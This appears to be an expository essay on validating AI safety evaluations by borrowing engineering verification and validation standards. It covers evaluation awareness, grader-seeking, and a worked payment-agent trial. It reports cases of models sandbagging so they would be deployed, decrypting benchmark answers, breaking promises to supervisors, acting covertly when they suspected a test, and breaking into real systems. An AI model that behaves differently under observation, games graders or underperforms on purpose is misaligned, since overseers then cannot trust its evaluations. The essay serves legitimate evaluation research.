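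The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations from after its release, so any difference from its actual rate had to come from the replay software rather than a change in what users asked. The software accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. This check resembles the engineers' practice of testing parts separately, and it identified a cause that a programmer can fix.

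The study used the same graders before and after release, so it shows that the forecasts predict the graders' verdicts. If the graders miss some kind of deception, they will miss it both times, and the forecasts will look accurate.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real work. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation. An agent may continue despite a warning, for example, if it thinks a test of caution is a test of persistence. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its correct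 purpose shifted the results substantially, and telling them an incorrect purpose shifted the results substantially in the opposite direction.

### When a model recognises the test

A flow meter disturbs the water it measures, but the disturbance obeys the same equations as the rest of the flow, so an engineer can calculate it or reduce it by fitting a smaller meter. A language model, unlike water, can infer that someone is measuring it and may then act differently.

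Suppose an agent breaks a rule at a rate a when it takes a situation for a test and at a rate b when it doesn't. It recognises a share s of test runs, and mistakes a share u of real tasks for tests. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

rate in use − rate in test = (s − u)(b − a).

With a = 2%, b = 12%, s = 90% and u = 5%, the rate is 3.0% in the test and 11.5% in use. Adding scenarios, seeds or graders would not change this error of 8.5 points, because their numbers don't appear in the formula. Smaller cells reduce the error in the heated bar, but no similar refinement works here, because the error comes from the model's response to the test as a whole.

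#### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test. They also searched for any reasoning about oversight, such as guesses about how a grader would score the answer.

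| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | States it unprompted | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows recognition when the model is asked, and the second shows recognition it mentions unprompted. The share of runs in which recognition could affect behaviour probably lies between the two, a range of 27% to 100% for the scheming tests. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, led to most of the classifications.

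A model may detect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. For all six, the classifiers scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

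Recognition appears to be increasing. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that, in one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, the share of transcripts showing awareness of a test rose from 2% for an early version to 20.6% for a late one. Anthropic's auditors use interpretability tools to look for cases in which a model internally treats a situation as a test and this influences its choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the auditors found strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for reporting neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour, so readers have an estimate related to s but none of b − a.

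#### How much behaviour changes

The measurements of b − a conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invites cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some runs without the line, which would make 34% too low an estimate of b.

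In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it showed signs of suspecting a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most blatant hazards could both arouse suspicion and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer to a simulated test, but guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

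Other researchers have inserted or deleted a model's statements that it is in a test, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises their results. These edits changed how often models acted covertly in one study, but had at most a small effect on open models' answers in another. These findings can all be true, because models differ and because a model may still recognise the test after the statement is deleted.

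*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognising a test might make a model behave well, because someone is checking, or badly, because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In one case from Apollo Research's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, described in the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and still acted covertly, underperforming on purpose so that its developer would deploy it. Recognition can also spoil a capability test. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

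### Models that follow their grader

A model may behave differently in tests because training rewards whatever a grader approves of. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

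The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then did a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The researchers taught the preferences through training because a capable model might recognise a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a test, and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

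They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the gap between the two rates grew from 0.7 to 4.2.

Højmark and colleagues also taught the models conflicting preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested four versions from the run on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions more often followed the preference attributed to the grader over those attributed to users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two of those three instead, the gap between how often the models followed each one changed comparatively little. So the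 later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

The researchers tested the method on planted behaviours before relying on it. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead, perhaps because its training had worked poorly. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests, the method found an average shift of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model.

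The results suggest that a late version might behave honestly in an evaluation because it infers that the evaluation rewards honesty, so its score can't show what it would do where nothing is graded. But the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and fine-tuning on documents may change a model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents many times to get reliable results, so vigji's failure to find the effect in Olmo 3 doesn't show that Olmo lacks the tendency.

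### Reducing the error

Making tests more realistic lowers s. In the table above, replayed conversations look almost exactly like real ones, which is strong evidence for this approach in ordinary chat. Agents are harder to test this way because the replay has to supply every tool's responses. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools for coding agents inside OpenAI. At first, a second model classified the imitation as the real run in 11.6% of pairs. When the imitator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

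Replaying has other limits. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations don't include tools that the old model never had. Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's recent conversations, and forecasts made with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were less accurate. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with OpenAI's data.

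Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods from training data to make them harder for models to recognise. Cam says the case for this still rests on intuition and conceptual arguments. Removing the descriptions could not hide the exam-style formatting that makes many tests recognisable.

Monitoring in use measures behaviour in the application domain directly, so it needs no extrapolation. It is also the only one of these methods that could reveal an unknown kind of discrepancy. Anthropic, for example, raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. However, monitoring provides evidence only after harm has become possible. One early measurement is also not enough. Williams and colleagues found that the rate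 of a given misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of that.

Evidence from a model's internals could help estimate b − a before release. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they made it act during a test as it did with real users. They could check that the adjustment had worked because they had planted the behaviour themselves. In an ordinary model, a direction that seems to represent "this is a test" might instead represent exam-style formatting, and suppressing it would not stop the model from recognising the test. If the adjustment changes the violation rate, the evaluator has reason to distrust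 the original score, but if nothing changes, the model may be consistent or the adjustment may have failed to suppress the recognition.

None of the three methods is sufficient alone. Monitoring is also needed to validate realistic tests and activation adjustments, by checking whether they predict the rates later measured in use.

### Validating the rule-breaking experiment

Suppose a company wants to use Lee and colleagues' harness to predict how often an agent will release payments that lack a required signature, and it requires the prediction to be within five percentage points of the actual rate.

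1. Write down the use, the quantity of interest and the tolerance, and freeze the grader.
2. Check the parts. Send the same requests to the harness's payment tool and the real one, compare the responses, and then compare complete workflows.
3. Use records from a few departments to adjust the harness, for instance the mix of tasks and how often tools return errors.
4. Record a forecast for departments that played no part in step 3.
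5. Let the agent handle real payments there. A separate system holds each payment until a person approves it, but the agent receives the same responses as it would without the hold. An agent that could see the hold might take the whole trial for a test.
6. Label a sample of cases by hand, including some in which the grader found no violation.

The trial may take a while. If one payment in 50 lacks a signature, the company needs about 20,000 payments to observe 400 unsigned ones.

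Suppose the harness predicts a violation rate of 10%, so the actual rate has to lie between 5% and 15%. The table shows three possible outcomes with 95% Wilson intervals, assuming independent cases and an exact forecast.

| Cases | Violations | Rate and interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44 | 11% (8.3–14.4%) | Passes |
| 400 | 88 | 22% (18.2–26.3%) | Fails |
| 100 | 14 | 14% (8.5–22.1%) | Undecided |

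A forecast of 22% would also fail if the actual rate were 10%, although the company would then lose a useful agent rather than money.

The average prediction can be within tolerance even when the predictions for individual types of payment are not. If the harness predicts 10% for both large and small payments, and the actual rates are 2% and 18%, an equal mix of the two averages exactly 10%. The company should therefore apply the tolerance to each type of payment it cares about, and collect enough cases of each.

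The company should also run the harness again with a line stating that the scenario is a test and, if it can access the model's activations, once more with the model's recognition of tests suppressed. Suppose the forecast passed, but the added line cuts the violation rate in the harness from 10% to 2%. The agreement with the live trial then depends on this agent seldom recognising the harness as a test. A later model that always recognised it could score 2% in the harness and still break the rule in 10% of real cases, so the company would have to treat the harness as unvalidated for that model until it repeated the live trial.

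## Judging whether the evidence is enough for a decision

A live trial of the payment agent could involve 20,000 payments, each approved by a person. A company that wants the agent to make payments without human approval has good reason to pay for such a trial, but a researcher choosing the next experiment does not. Engineers have several procedures for working out how much checking a decision needs.

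### Sandia's maturity model

*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) proposes a table for assessing simulation work. The table comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and has six elements: how closely the simulated shape matches the real object, how far the equations rest on physics rather than fitted data, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification.

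Each element has four levels. For code verification, developers at level 0 rely on their own judgement. At level 1, they test the software regularly and compare some results with known solutions. At level 2, they also measure the order of accuracy of some algorithms, and someone reviews the work. At level 3, they measure the order of accuracy of every important algorithm, and independent reviewers check the work.

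Assessors score each element separately, and the people who need the results set a required level for each. In one example the scores were 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the requirements were 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the largest shortfall was in the last element, uncertainty quantification. Oberkampf and colleagues wanted assessors to ignore the requirements when scoring, to keep the scores objective.

The scores describe how thorough the checking was, not how accurate the predictions are. For example, if engineers find that weld strength varies and calculate the effect on their results, their uncertainty score may rise from 0 to 1 even though their predictions are no more accurate.

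Validation and uncertainty quantification can each score at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. A team that has done no solution verification can't score more than 2 for validation, however good its measurements are, because numerical error could be affecting the comparison with experiment.

### Matching the checks to the risk

Pilch (2006) proposed grading the expected rigour by how much risk the decision maker would tolerate. Oberkampf and colleagues, including Pilch, later left risk out of their scale because it is expensive to estimate and tolerance for it varies from person to person. Medical device engineers instead made risk their starting point.

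The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published their standard, V&V 40, in 2018. Its principle, according to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, is that a model's credibility should match how heavily people rely on it as evidence. A team first states the question and the *context of use*, which is the simulation's role in answering it. It then rates the risk, which combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The risk determines how rigorous the checks must be.

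Suppose a manufacturer simulates a blood pump to predict how much it will damage blood cells. The simulation needs much stronger evidence if it replaces laboratory tests of the pump than if it supplements them, because those tests may expose an error in the simulation that could otherwise injure patients.

A team that can't run the necessary checks can rely less on the result. Suppose the payment agent can tell when it is being tested, and its real violation rate is 8.5 percentage points higher than the forecast. If the agent works alone, the company gets 85 more violations than forecast for every 1,000 payments that lack a signature. If a person reviews each payment and catches 95% of violations, about four of those 85 get through. An evaluation too weak to justify unsupervised use may therefore be good enough for supervised use.

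The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped develop V&V 40. Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues explain that disagreement over how much validation was enough had held back acceptance of simulations, particularly by regulators. *Credibility assessment process in regulatory submissions* (Hariharan and Morrison, 2019) describes a case in which the FDA and a device company applied the standard to a real submission.

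*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) points out that V&V 40 implicitly assumes engineers will validate a model with new, well-controlled laboratory tests. Later FDA guidance extends the approach to a general framework, and *A risk and credibility framework for in silico clinical trials of medical devices* (2023) adapts it to simulated clinical trials. Safety evaluators would also have to adapt it, because a language model, unlike a pump, may recognise that it is being tested.

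#### NASA's standard

NASA wrote its *Standard for Models and Simulations* after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current version (2024) contains 43 requirements, which specify what a team must do and report but not how. A NASA programme can adapt them with approval from the agency's technical authority.

Like V&V 40, NASA-STD-7009B rates how serious the decision is and how much the simulation influences it. It then separates two assessments that earlier versions combined. The *capability assessment* covers the model itself, including its data, verification, validation and development. The *results assessment* covers one use of the model, including whether the model suits that use, the quality of the inputs, the uncertainty, and how sensitive the results are to changes. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the scale runs from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4.

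This separation is useful when a company applies one harness to many models. The company could assess the payment tool, the scorer and the scenarios once, but would need a new results assessment for each model, because a later model might recognise the harness as a test.

### Which recommendations carry over

Jakeman and colleagues also treat trust as a matter of degree and cite Sandia's model. Their 16 recommendations for learned models of physical systems fall into three groups when applied to safety experiments.

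| Carry over | Recommendations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directly (8) | State the purpose; specify the domains; choose the quantities of interest; document the data, its processing and the choice of training settings; test the software and make the work reproducible; compare with alternatives | These involve planning, records and controls, and need no theory of how the model behaves |
| With changes (6) | Document the model structure; verify the code on test problems; verify accuracy on realistic benchmarks; measure sensitivity to seeds and settings; validate for the purpose; quantify uncertainty | Known answers and repeated runs are available, but there is usually no expected convergence rate, large training runs are too expensive to repeat, and a model may recognise a test |
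| Barely (2) | Calibrate the model's inputs probabilistically; explain how it makes predictions | Most experiments have no unknown physical input to calibrate, and explanations of a language model need validation themselves |

Comparison with alternatives also works well for safety experiments because they already have natural baselines. The honesty experiment can be compared with a copy of the model fine-tuned on ordinary data, the autoencoder experiment with a random encoder, and a forecast of behaviour after release with the assumption that nothing will change. Leaving out a strong baseline can make a method look much better than it is. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning had outperformed standard methods on fluid equations. Of those papers, 79% had used weak baselines.

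A team may have good reason not to publish its tests of dangerous capabilities, but it can let a trusted outside group rerun them to check whether the results can be reproduced.

Calibration is the part of scientific computing practice that carries over least well to safety evaluations. An example of calibration is inferring the friction under a glacier. The closest equivalent in a safety evaluation is probably estimating a grader's catch rate from labelled transcripts, which corrects the measurement without changing the model.

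### An assessment sheet for the three experiments

Sandia's table needs two changes before a safety team can use it. Its first element, the accuracy of the simulated shape, becomes the realism of the test. Its second element gives level 0 to any model that is purely a statistical fit to data, so every language model would score 0. A more useful second element is how clearly the team has defined what it is measuring. Sandia's engineers added a similar element, on the customer's requirements, when they revised the table in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013).

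In the sheet below, level 0 means judgement alone and level 1 means informal or partial checks. Level 2 means measured checks on most of the important points, with some review. Level 3 means measured checks on all of them, with independent review. The entries are invented and describe a team that has repeated all three experiments and had a colleague review everything marked 2.

| | Honesty | Autoencoder | Rule-breaking |
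|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 2: difference from a copy trained on ordinary data, chosen in advance | 1: "deception" means whatever the labelled texts share | 2: written definition of a violation; idle runs counted separately |
| Realism | 1: benchmark questions | 1: short invented texts | 1: imaginary organisations |
| Code verification | 2: gradients match a reference; grader agrees with labelled answers | 2: program recovers planted directions | 2: harness scores scripted agents correctly |
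| Solution verification | 1: one run at half the learning rate | 0: one width and one seed | 1: double the token budget on ten scenarios |
| Validation | 0: no real conversations | 1: a few real texts from one source | 0: no real workplace |
| Uncertainty | 2: five seeds, paired questions, range for grader error | 1: sampling error only | 1: sampling error only |
| Main gap | Behaviour towards real users | Other seeds; effect of changing the activations | Behaviour in real work |
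| Decision it could support | Publish a finding about this training recipe | Choose which directions to study next | Choose an agent for a supervised trial |

An exploratory paper might need level 1 on every element except realism and validation, where level 0 is enough if the paper makes claims only about the test. The honesty and rule-breaking experiments meet this standard. The autoencoder experiment falls one level short on solution verification, which the team could fix by training a few more autoencoders with different seeds and widths.

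Letting the agent release payments without approval might require level 3 for definition, code verification, validation and uncertainty, and level 2 for the other two. The rule-breaking experiment falls short on all six, and by three levels on validation. These required levels are judgements, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

Some practical decisions need little evidence because a mistake would do little harm. The honesty result is enough to justify removing bad medical advice from a training set, even without validation, because the developer would lose only some poor data if the result were wrong.

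### A good average with a fatal gap

Suppose the team raises every score for the rule-breaking experiment to 3 except validation, which stays at 0. The average is now 2.5. Another team that scores 2 on every element has a lower average, but it has some measurements from real work. A manager who compared the averages would choose the evaluation that nobody has tested against reality.

From the start, Oberkampf and colleagues opposed averaging scores. They compared it to calculating the breaking strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links. But they expected managers to demand a summary, so they recommended always giving the minimum, average and maximum together. In an example with four subsystems, these were 0, 1.1 and 2.0, and a manager who sees the 0 knows to ask what is missing.

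Even the minimum score can't reveal a problem that the sheet doesn't cover. In the exercises where Claude models broke into real systems, a team could have scored well on grading and statistics without checking whether the network was isolated.

The other main criticism is that teams fill in the table without changing how they work. When Hills and colleagues reviewed the table's use at Sandia, they found large differences in rigour between assessments and persistent concerns that the assessments had little impact. They tried a revised version on four weapons projects, including one on the B61 bomb while carried by an aircraft. Participants said the exercise improved communication with the people who would use the results and made them think about verification and validation. But some found it too complicated and subjective, and customers were not always willing to state what level they needed.

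Hills and colleagues replied that the purpose had always been to communicate what simulations could do and to plan further work, not to grade them. They removed the word "maturity" from the names of the levels, listed the evidence relevant to each level, and trained specialists to join the assessment teams. They rejected a single index because it would imply "a quantitative formality that is likely to be deceptive". If assessors can't agree on a score, the revised charts show the lowest, middle and highest scores.

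These changes make a careless assessment easier to spot, but they don't show that the table improves analysts' work. Hills and colleagues left open whether any version does, and how to weigh its benefits against its cost. Until someone measures whether it helps, the best reason to fill in the table is to find gaps.

### An order of work for a limited budget

Suppose a team has about 60 hours of machine time for the honesty experiment. Each fine-tuning run takes two hours and each evaluation half an hour.

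1. *Specify the quantity of interest* (no machine time). The team has to decide which control to use and how large a difference would matter. If it decides later, it may choose the comparison with the most striking result.
2. *Run tests with known answers* (1 hour). A bug found now costs an hour. The same bug found after step 4 could waste 34 hours.
3. *Measure the noise* (8 hours). The team evaluates one model in six set-ups and repeats the fine-tuning twice with the same seed. If the noise is larger than the difference that matters, the team needs to reduce it before going on.
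4. *Repeat the runs* (25 hours). Five seeds for each of the two recipes show how much the results vary between training runs.
5. *Refine* (27 hours). The team doubles the amount of data, with three seeds for each recipe. This comes after step 4 because the team needs the spread between seeds to tell whether a change in the score is real.
6. *Validate* (mostly people's time). The team compares the results with real conversations. This comes last because the grader should no longer be changing, and because data that the team has used to fix the experiment can't also serve as an independent test of it.

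If the budget runs out after step 4, the team can still publish a claim about this amount of data and this test. It can't do the same after a large refinement study with one seed, because it wouldn't know whether the trend came from the extra data or from chance.

A company making a release decision should keep this order, but set aside money for validation at the beginning and start arranging the live trial early. In the US weapons simulation programme, Oberkampf and colleagues found that poor coordination between computation and experiments was one of the most common and damaging problems in validation.

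A quick check against reality is worthwhile even before step 2. Hills and colleagues wanted some evidence that a simulation suited its application before anyone did a full assessment. For the rule-breaking experiment, a finance clerk could read five scenarios and point out anything that would never happen in a real office.

### What published evaluations document

AI evaluations published in 2025 and 2026 document some of these elements better than others. Several include refinement, such as Anthropic's tests with increasing numbers of attacks and the UK AI Security Institute's tests with increasing token budgets.

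Reporting of uncertainty is less consistent. NIST has published statistical methods for it, but the intervals on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard left out variation between tasks and scaffolds.

Developers' validation is often incomplete. After release, OpenAI checked its forecasts with the same automatic graders that had produced them. A critic pointed out that Anthropic had not reported how much Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed when it recognised a test.

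Some developers publish checks of the harness, as in *Anchor*, but outsiders found many of the faults in popular agent benchmarks. These examples show that a reader can't assume a team ran a check just because it is easy, though they don't show how often teams skip such checks.

Standards bodies are starting to address learned systems. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of how to organise the evidence. UL 4600 requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies its standard.

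AI developers could adopt one of NASA's older rules with almost no extra work. The 2008 version of NASA's standard required teams to document what they had done on certain points, and to state clearly if they had done nothing. A system card that followed this rule would have an entry for every element on the sheet, and one might read, "We did not test the harness with a scripted violation."
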